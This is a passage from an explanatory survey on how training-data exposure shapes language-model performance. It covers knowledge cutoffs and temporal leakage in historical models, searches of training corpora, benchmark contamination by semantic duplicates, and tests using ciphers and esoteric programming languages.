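The rewriting lowered the scores of both modern models and raised those of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM. Talkie's score hardly changed. If the rewritten questions had simply been harder or easier, all the scores would have moved in the same direction. Familiarity with the wording therefore affects accuracy, even when answering requires no new facts or skills.

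### Later facts in old text

Temporal leakage occurs when text from after the cutoff gets into the training data. A library may have the wrong date for a book, or an old book may have a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but some got through. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, although it misdated some of them. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

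Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to catalogue dates. The date listed for a journal or other series may be the year the series began, so volumes from long after 1913 passed their filter. An early version of the model could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its data included later volumes of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

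To measure leakage, the researchers described events to the models and asked them for the year and an explanation. The strict score requires the right year and correct information beyond the description, while the relaxed score requires only the extra information. The researchers used 1,744 events that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern model, could explain, and that model also graded the answers.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
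|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, post-trained | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The scores after the cutoff are low, but a model that recalls little would score low even if later text had leaked into its training data. The post-trained TypewriterLM seems to leak less than the post-trained talkie (0.6% compared with 0.9%), but it also recalls far less about its own period. If leaked events were as easy to recall as others, dividing the relaxed score after the cutoff by the one before it would correct for this difference. By that estimate, about 1.7% of later events leaked into talkie's training data and 3% into TypewriterLM's, so TypewriterLM would have more leakage. These estimates rest on only about nine answers for talkie and seven for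 TypewriterLM. They may also be too low, since a leaked fact probably appears in fewer documents than an ordinary one and is harder to recall.

Post-training can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After the training judged by Sonnet, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in lists, like a modern web article. Testers can avoid this by using the base model, but base models answer questions badly, as the table shows.

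Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach with TypewriterLM. Every response in its fine-tuning data uses only words from a historical passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) instead used GPT-5-nano to filter out fine-tuning examples with time-sensitive facts. The filtering prompt gives "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as an example to keep, but React 18 came out in 2022, so keeping such facts would leak later information into any model with an earlier cutoff.

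### Tests of discovery

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and checking whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on early attempts at this kind of test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and described physical phenomena to it, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, an idea close to light quanta, but it failed in most cases.

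Such failures don't show that the missing physics was the obstacle. When Luo and colleagues tested GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model by the same developer, it passed the strict test on only 5.6% of the events before its cutoff, so it is weak on familiar material too. A fairer test would also ask the model to derive results that physicists had published before 1900.

Leakage could also produce misleading successes. Zhang reports that talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. If a model with a 1911 cutoff produced general relativity, its developers would have to show that it hadn't learned the theory from a misdated book.

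### Stated and effective cutoffs in ordinary models

Developers of ordinary models often state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data should contain no text. Luo and colleagues cite 2024 work by Cheng and colleagues showing that this date differs from the effective cutoff, the date up to which the model has good knowledge.

A model's effective cutoff date can be earlier than its stated one because web crawls collect many old pages, and people have had little time to write about the latest events. The effective date can also vary by subject, for example if the crawl has many recent news stories but mostly old copies of a software manual. Newer post-training data can make it later than the end of the pretraining text. A chat product with web search may give even later facts that its model never trained on.

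Results from Luo and colleagues allow a rough comparison with an ordinary model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 0.86 bits per byte on events up to its 2023 cutoff and 1.21 on later ones. That is an increase of 42%, compared with 41% for Talkie. Llama was tested on only 38 later events, so the close match may be a coincidence.

Accuracy on problems published before and after a cutoff is harder to interpret. Suppose that a model solves 70% of the older programming problems in a collection and 50% of the newer ones. The newer problems might simply be harder. To check, a tester could use a second model whose cutoff is later than all the problems and whose data covers both groups equally well. If the second model solves 74% of the older problems and 66% of the newer ones, difficulty accounts for about 8 points of the drop, leaving

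(70 − 50) − (74 − 66) = 12 points

Those 12 points still don't show that the newer problems are out-of-distribution, because the first model may have recalled answers to the older ones. In that case, the 50% score is the better measure of its skill, and the drop shows that its score on the older problems was inflated.

### New questions of a familiar kind

A question written after the cutoff can still be of a familiar kind. A new algebra exam, for example, tests the same algebra as the old ones. The HellaSwag results are consistent with this, since GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM did about as well on the full test as on the timeless topics alone. However, their scores were not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so modern topics could not have lowered them much.

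The answer to an open research problem can draw on existing ideas. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its training data can't have included the disproof, because nobody had found one. Zhang reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the disproof a real conceptual advance, but one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

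A model cannot, however, infer arbitrary facts from earlier text. Without leakage, talkie could only guess who won the 1960 US presidential election, even though this kind of question is very familiar. The cutoff date is therefore a good guide to the facts a model lacks but not to the skills, because text from before the cutoff may already have taught everything a new problem requires.

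## Searching the training corpus for what the model has seen

To find out which skills a model could have learned from its training text, researchers have to search that text. Outsiders can do this only when developers publish the training data. Most searches so far have examined the data behind GPT-J and Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a corpus called the Pile, or behind the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI.

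### Looking up an exact string

Reading trillions of words for every query would take far too long, so search tools sort the text in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that uses a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes, ordered alphabetically by suffix. For the string "aabaca", the sorted suffixes are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca, so the array is 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4, counting positions from 0.

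All suffixes that begin with the same letters are next to each other in this list. To count how often "a" occurs, the program finds the first and last entries that begin with "a", which here span four entries. Each step halves the range left to search, so a list of 1.4 trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

The index needs 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its place in the order. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes up about 10 terabytes, and one large machine can build it in two days. Counting how often a phrase occurs then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase is. Liu, Min and colleagues built indexes for four open corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total.

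*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended the engine to compare a model's whole answer with its training data, including the post-training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the full training data totals 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps.

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
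2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, based on how common each token is. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in a test of 98 conversations, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the prompt and answer, giving rare words more weight.

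OLMoTrace searches an OLMo model's training data for word-for-word matches with its output, which takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. When an OLMo model solved a problem from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the tool found one line of the model's working in the post-training data. That line calculated the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that such a match doesn't show that the document caused the output.

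Exact search misses text that has been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source, because each renamed variable breaks the exact match.

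A string's absence from the corpus is also normal. Liu, Min and colleagues took passages from a held-out part of the Pile and searched the rest of the corpus for the longest match to the words before each token. The median match was only six tokens. These passages came from the same sources as the training text, so a prompt can be typical of the training data and still match only a short phrase of it.

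### Searching by meaning

Embedding search looks for similar meaning instead of identical words. An embedding model is trained to turn passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Researchers split the corpus into chunks, embed each chunk and the prompt, and retrieve the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the prompt's. They usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

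*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) applied this method to the complete pretraining corpora of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models. The chunks were 512 tokens long and overlapped by 50 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk would appear whole in the next. The search retrieved 100 chunks for each query and reranked them with a slower, more precise comparison.

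Embedding search can find a reworded question, but it takes a lot of compute because every chunk has to pass through a neural network. It can also miss a single relevant sentence in a long chunk about something else, because that sentence may hardly affect the chunk's embedding. The biggest weakness is that embeddings mostly reflect topic and wording. Two logic puzzles about neighbours and their pets will have similar embeddings even if one is much harder. A story about seating guests may need the same algorithm as a question about scheduling trains, yet their embeddings will be far apart.

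### Early studies of frequency and accuracy

The first large studies counted how often the terms in a question appeared in the corpus. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on multiplying numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth. For addition, overall accuracy was 88% and the gap was 17 points.

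Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so the experiment compared more frequent numbers with less frequent ones, all well within the support of the training distribution.

Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim, and the gap probably has more than one cause. Small and round numbers are common in text, but they are also easier to multiply, so a model that had seen every number equally often might still do better with 20 than with 47. In converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap disappeared and accuracy reached 99.6% once the prompt contained eight examples.

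Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did more to separate how often a model had seen a fact from how hard the question was. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

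A comparison with human accuracy on a second set of questions tested whether questions about rare facts were just harder. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models. The comparison is imperfect because the people could read a relevant Wikipedia page, and pages about obscure subjects tend to be short.

Kandpal and colleagues got stronger evidence by retraining. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model was much less accurate on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus. Both models did badly on questions that had few. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps because its corpus was that much smaller, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from less training.

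The counts were rough. In a sample of 300, only 33% of the "relevant" documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some. The researchers also discarded questions with a count of zero, because the zeros were probably errors in identifying names. As a result, their curve covers rare facts but not facts missing from the corpus.

They also ranked the trivia questions by number of relevant documents in each of five open corpora. The rankings were very similar, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. An open corpus may therefore show roughly which facts are rare in a closed model's training data, at least for general web text.

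In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) counted documents in the Pile that contained related phrases from both a question and its answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the smaller Pythia models scored below 10% on questions with about 150 matches, although guessing would score 25%. Those questions included more mathematics and reasoning problems, so a tester who looked only at the counts could have mistaken a difference in subject for an effect of exposure.

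Counting how often something appears in the corpus can't, on its own, separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty. Researchers can separate them by changing the training data, as Kandpal and colleagues did. Others have done this by planting invented tasks in a corpus at chosen frequencies.

### Tracing answers to facts and procedures

Exposure matters more for some tasks than for others. Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities that Pythia models gave to correct answers with those predicted from phrase counts in the training corpus. The match was strongest for trivia, weaker for MMLU and insignificant for translation. As the models grew, the match became closer for trivia, but on the other tasks larger models did better while following the counts less closely.

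*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines which training documents affected particular answers from two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The training data is private, but several of the researchers worked at Cohere and could use it.

In principle, one could measure a document's effect by removing it and training the model again. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

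influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

- θ is the model's parameters, and f(θ) is the log-probability the model gives to its answer.
- ∇L(x, θ) is the gradient of the loss on document x. Training on x moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which explains the minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from one document into an estimate of how far the parameters would actually move.
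- ∇f(θ) shows how that movement would change the probability of the answer.

H is far too large to compute for models of this size, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it. In a smaller-scale check, they removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and trained again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

For each of two models, researchers ranked 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

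The documents that influenced mathematical answers tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents often included a formula or code for calculating slopes from any two points. Such documents appeared for all 20 slope questions in the larger model and 16 of the 20 in the smaller one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas most factual questions depended on their own documents.

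The models might rely on documents that contain the exact sums but were too rare to appear in a sample of this size. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the sample contained intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that ranked below the top 500. They ignored fine-tuning data and chose tasks on which the models already scored at least 80%, so the results show how models succeed at easy mathematics but offer little evidence about why they fail at harder problems.

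A search for a slope question with particular numbers might therefore find nothing, even though the model learned to answer it from code in the corpus.

### Semantic duplicates in the data of Olmo 3

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a newer open-data model from the Allen Institute, for items that could teach a model to solve specific test problems. The paper's definition of a semantic duplicate includes both a reworded test problem and a more general problem whose solution would also solve the test problem.

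They embedded all the post-training data but only a random 1% of the pretraining data. For each test problem, they took the closest 0.1% of items in each of five datasets, then selected either the 100 closest or 100 at random from each set. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each selected item duplicated the test problem, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the items Flash had flagged.

The search covered two programming benchmarks. MBPP contains short Python tasks for beginners, such as flattening a nested list. CodeForces contains competition problems, often presented as a story. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. Checking only the closest match for each CodeForces problem would have found duplicates for 28% of them. Easier competition problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

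Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they didn't search most of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. In a sample they labelled by hand, the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem.

Errors in the other direction could raise the figures. The judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs in some categories of non-duplicates. With 500 candidates per problem, even a 1% error rate would produce about five false duplicates per problem, and a problem counts if it has just one. The second check should have removed many of these. But under its instructions, a training problem also passed if it supplied an important insight for a major part of the test problem, so the 76% includes some problems for which the corpus contains substantial help but not the same task.

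The result for MBPP is easier to believe, since any large collection of Python code will contain functions that flatten lists.

Developers usually try to remove test questions from training data by looking for shared strings. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
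| GPT-4's (shared 50-character string) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's (13 words in a row) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which may have removed some of the easiest duplicates to catch, so the filters might do somewhat better on raw data. The team's filtering also missed word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. The team has since fixed this error.

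### Training on duplicates and on merely similar text

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they affect scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of half of a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement extended beyond the first one.

Besides MBPP and ZebraLogic, the researchers used murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark. Each story comes from a tree of facts that determines which of two suspects is guilty. To make duplicates, they generated new stories from the same tree, sometimes after changing branches that didn't affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples.

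| Benchmark and training data | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MuSR: similar text, not duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| MBPP: no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
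| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP: similar text, not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |
| ZebraLogic: no fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: paraphrased duplicates | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic: similar text, not duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |

On MuSR, training on half the mysteries raised scores just as much on the other half, but scores on the related benchmark did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model improves on new items from the same benchmark but not on other tests of the same ability.

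The evidence that the improvement doesn't carry over to related benchmarks is weak. MuSR was paired with a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would score about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement. ZebraLogic was paired with science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The improvement did carry over in the fairest comparison, between MBPP and HumanEval, which both test short Python functions. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%.

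Another possible explanation for the MuSR result is that the worked solutions taught the model a better way to reason about such stories. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions, accuracy reached about 82% rather than 86–87%.

A further experiment used a lower dose, based on the researchers' estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They applied this rate to 125 murder mysteries, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each mystery. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The dose also seems high for a realistic test, since 5% of the training examples came from a single benchmark.

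Similar text that didn't contain duplicates gave no clear gain on any benchmark, and it lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. This is unsurprising for MuSR, because the corpus held nothing like its mysteries; the closest text had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The MBPP result is more informative, because the corpus contained a lot of Python code that closely resembled the test problems.

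### What duplicates mean for the edge of the data

A string filter would remove almost no MBPP problems, even though Olmo 3 had trained on equivalents of all of them. Success on MBPP is therefore weak evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar problems, and its failures there are unlikely to be caused by a complete lack of exposure.

Distance in embedding space is only a rough guide to this kind of familiarity. The share of duplicates was near zero among pairs with low similarity and rose to 60–85% above 0.8, so a sizeable minority of even the closest pairs posed different problems. It matters more whether learning to solve one problem would teach the method for the other. The researchers had no simple formula for that, so they had to ask a language model about each pair.

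MuSR comes closer to an out-of-distribution test. The researchers found no similar mysteries in the post-training data or the pretraining sample, and when they added some to the training data, accuracy on other mysteries rose by about 20 points. This resembles the experiments in which restoring missing data repaired a failure. But Olmo 3 already chose correctly between two suspects 66% of the time before the addition, so it had some relevant skill. The worked solutions included with the added mysteries may also account for part of the gain.

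Finding an exact copy of a problem in the corpus doesn't show that the model can solve that kind of problem, either. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy was at most 0.04%, the same as for models that had never trained on MATH. The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. Olmo 3's improvement did extend to new problems, possibly because it had 7 billion parameters and extensive training before it saw any duplicates, whereas these models had at most 344 million parameters.

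### Whether similarity predicts performance

If similarity to the training data were a good guide to where models fail, it would predict their benchmark scores. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) compared two large corpora with standard benchmarks using six measures of similarity, including differences in word frequencies, cosine similarity and perplexity.

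None of the measures correlated significantly with accuracy across tasks, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Within a task, the examples that a model got right weren't consistently closer to a training document than the ones it got wrong. The measures also didn't agree significantly on which tasks were most similar to the training data.

Similarity to the training data did matter when Yauney and colleagues kept the task the same. They had a model trained mostly on English classify whether a post came from an online forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. Accuracy was highest in English and fell as they translated more of each post into another language. They then had the model classify whether each post was written before or after noon. The posts were just as similar to the training data, but accuracy dropped to the level of guessing because the new task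 was much harder.

The researchers don't consider the idea refuted. All the benchmarks may be so close to the corpora that the differences are too small to matter, and the models had at most about 7 billion parameters.

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) replied in *LMD3* that similarity can explain performance if one measures it well. Instead of looking for the closest document, they estimated density, or how much training text lies around a question q:

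density(q) = (1/n) × Σ K(x, q)

Here n is the number of training passages, and the function K is large when passage x is close to q in embedding space and shrinks towards zero as the distance between them grows.

They first added paraphrases of 1,000 MMLU test questions to a fine-tuning set for Llama 2 7B. This raised both the density around those questions and the model's accuracy, and accuracy rose more when more paraphrases were added. The density estimate reliably predicted the improvement.

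The results for pretraining data were less clear. Kirchenbauer and colleagues divided the Pile into 3.5 billion short passages and measured the surprisal of various texts under Pythia, meaning how improbable they were according to the model. Passages from the Pile had lower surprisal when they had close neighbours. For MMLU questions, the density of neighbouring passages had no significant effect on the surprisal of the question and only a small effect on that of the correct answer. When the researchers measured density using a random sample of the corpus instead of the nearest neighbours, Pile passages in denser regions had slightly higher surprisal. They suggest that in high dimensions, a point that is fairly close to many random passages may not be very close to any passage.

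Yauney and colleagues had proposed a more direct test: training models on data that varied in its similarity to a task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did this by scoring pretraining documents for similarity to benchmark questions and keeping the top 10% of the text, which improved the models.

These findings are compatible. Similarity has an effect when researchers hold the task fixed and change the data or the language, but it predicts performance poorly across tasks because their difficulty varies so much. Changing the data can also add semantic duplicates of test items. The most relevant 10% of a web corpus probably contains many of them, and they would help even if the merely similar documents did nothing.

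### Why a failed search doesn't prove absence

A search can confirm that a model trained on something, but finding no match doesn't rule it out. Embedding search misses matches that rank too low for anyone to check, and exact search misses paraphrases and translations. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to English questions in influential documents written in Spanish or Portuguese.

Searching only a sample of the corpus misses even more duplicates. If the full pretraining corpus contains m duplicates of a problem, the chance that a 1% random sample includes none of them is about 0.99^m. The sample misses them all 90% of the time when there are 10 duplicates, and 37% of the time when there are 100. A 95% chance of catching at least one requires about 300 duplicates, or about 430 if the judge fails to flag 30% of the duplicates in the sample.

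Even a complete search could miss the relevant material. A model may have learned a method from one document and the facts to use with it from another, in which case no single document would resemble the question.

Testers can estimate how much a search misses by adding reworded versions of known questions to the index and counting how many the search retrieves. If it finds 95 out of 100, the lack of a match for a real test question is stronger evidence that the corpus doesn't contain it, though only for the kinds of rewording the testers included.

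## Altered and unfamiliar tasks given to deployed models

Outside researchers cannot search the secret training data of commercial models or retrain those models without part of it, but they can change the prompt. They take a task that a model does well, change it to a version that is rarer in ordinary text, and measure how much accuracy falls. If the new version needs the same reasoning and is no harder, the drop is evidence that the model does worse on tasks farther from its training data.

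That condition is hard to meet. A 40-point drop may come partly from rarity and partly from extra steps, awkward tokens or longer answers. Testers also have to guess at rarity from public proxies, such as the number of code repositories in a programming language. We know that talkie's training text contained practically no Python, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much code in any obscure language GPT-5.4 was trained on.

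### Counterfactual tasks and ciphers

Wu and colleagues called their tests counterfactual tasks because each one changes an assumption that normally holds. Besides sums in unusual number bases, the tests included a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The 2023 models usually did better than chance but much worse than on the ordinary versions.

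McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-4 on ciphers that move every letter the same number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 was much better at decoding a shift of 13, which turns "cat" into "png", than a shift of 12, which turns it into "omf". Decoding takes the same steps either way, but people online have long used the 13-place shift to hide spoilers, while the 12-place shift is rare.

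In another test, the cipher stayed the same and only the hidden message varied. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were probable sequences of words but only 13% of those that were improbable. The letter-by-letter work is the same in both cases, so the gap is unlikely to come from the difficulty of decoding. A model that has learned which sentences are common will tend to write one of those, even when the message decodes to something else.

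When McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview in 2024, rare versions of a task lowered its accuracy much less than they had for earlier models. It still decoded 92% of the most probable messages but 47% of the least probable. A model that writes down each shifted letter can use the same familiar routine for a cipher shift of 12 as for more common shifts. Testers have therefore needed more unusual settings to find failures in newer models.

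### The same problems in obscure programming languages

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a tape of numbers and change them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer reads in any of four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda has functions but no variables, and a Shakespeare program is written as the script of a play. In principle, each language can run any algorithm that Python can.

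The problems are divided into four difficulty levels of 20 each, and range from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program counts as correct only if it passes all six tests. The published Python and JavaScript scores, which cover four models, range from 98.8% to 100%. In the esoteric languages, the best score by any model with any prompting method was 11.2%, and no model solved a problem above the easiest level.

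All the models received about 80 to 140 lines of documentation for the language. In some runs they also saw three solved examples. In others, they could revise a program up to five times after seeing the errors from running it in an interpreter. The table shows the scores in Befunge-98, the language in which models did best.

| Model | Documentation only | With three examples | With interpreter feedback |
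|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 2.5% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | 6.2% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0% or 2.5% (the paper gives both) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all five languages, the examples raised the average by less than one percentage point. Adding a second model to criticise the failed programs didn't improve on plain interpreter feedback. Sampling noise can't explain the low scores, because with eight attempts per problem, GPT-5.4's average across the languages rose only from 1.5% to 2.5%, and no model solved a problem above the easiest level.

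Sharma and Chopra estimated how rare the languages are in training data by counting the GitHub repositories tagged with each one. Python had about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. The project page for *EsoLang-Bench*, from March 2026, had put the gap at 5,000 to 100,000 times, so such estimates are rough.

The counts also don't predict which esoteric languages are hardest for the models. Whitespace has 125 tagged repositories and Befunge-98 only 86, yet no model solved any Whitespace problem. The paper argues that the type of failure changes as languages get scarcer, because GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs with the wrong logic in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but mostly invalid programs in the other three. That argument treats Whitespace as scarcer than Befunge-98, which contradicts the paper's own figures. A language's design probably matters at least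 as much as its rarity. In Whitespace, for instance, models kept adding visible characters, which make a program invalid, even after an explicit instruction not to.

One of the researchers solved most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, which shows that the tasks are possible, though they may still be harder than in Python. Sharma and Chopra concede that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as one using an invented language with matched complexity and varying amounts of training exposure.

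### What tools changed

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), the same researchers' next study, gave models much more help. It ran six models as coding agents, which can edit files and run programs. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in one long session, with unlimited use of the interpreter and three submissions per problem. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Two of the models had also taken the original test, and their scores from that test, shown below, are the best from any prompting method.

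| Language | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.4, as an agent | Kimi K2.5, prompted | Kimi K2.5, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4's training data was presumably the same in both studies, so lack of exposure alone can't explain why it failed nearly everything in the first one. The low scores measured what the model could do from documentation in a few attempts.

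In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, a strategy called metaprogramming. To add two integers, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500 bytes of output passed. The same problem takes one line in Python. The Python and Brainfuck solutions share an algorithm, but the Brainfuck one also requires keeping track of every digit, sign and position on the tape, so a drop in performance from Python to Brainfuck reflects more than unfamiliarity.

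When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. GPT-5.4 did about as well with generators in JavaScript or Rust as with Python ones, while Opus did somewhat worse with Rust. According to a summary by Sharma and colleagues, the ban hardly affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare because the agents could already write those languages directly. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved far more Brainfuck problems than the five it solved with interpreter feedback alone. The longer session, saved files and extra test runs must account for much of that gain.

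Weaker models gained little from written advice to use this strategy, but two of them improved greatly when given helper code for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without advice to build generators, and 64 with a small library of helper code that contained no solutions. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5 without help, 8 with the advice and 53 with the library. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved fewer than 10 in every condition.

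Sharma and colleagues found a difference between models that ordinary tests don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, the six agents scored within 6.6 percentage points of one another, but their averages across the four esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. The researchers don't claim that these languages are formally out-of-distribution, since they can't inspect the closed models' data.

### Accuracy on tables as columns are added

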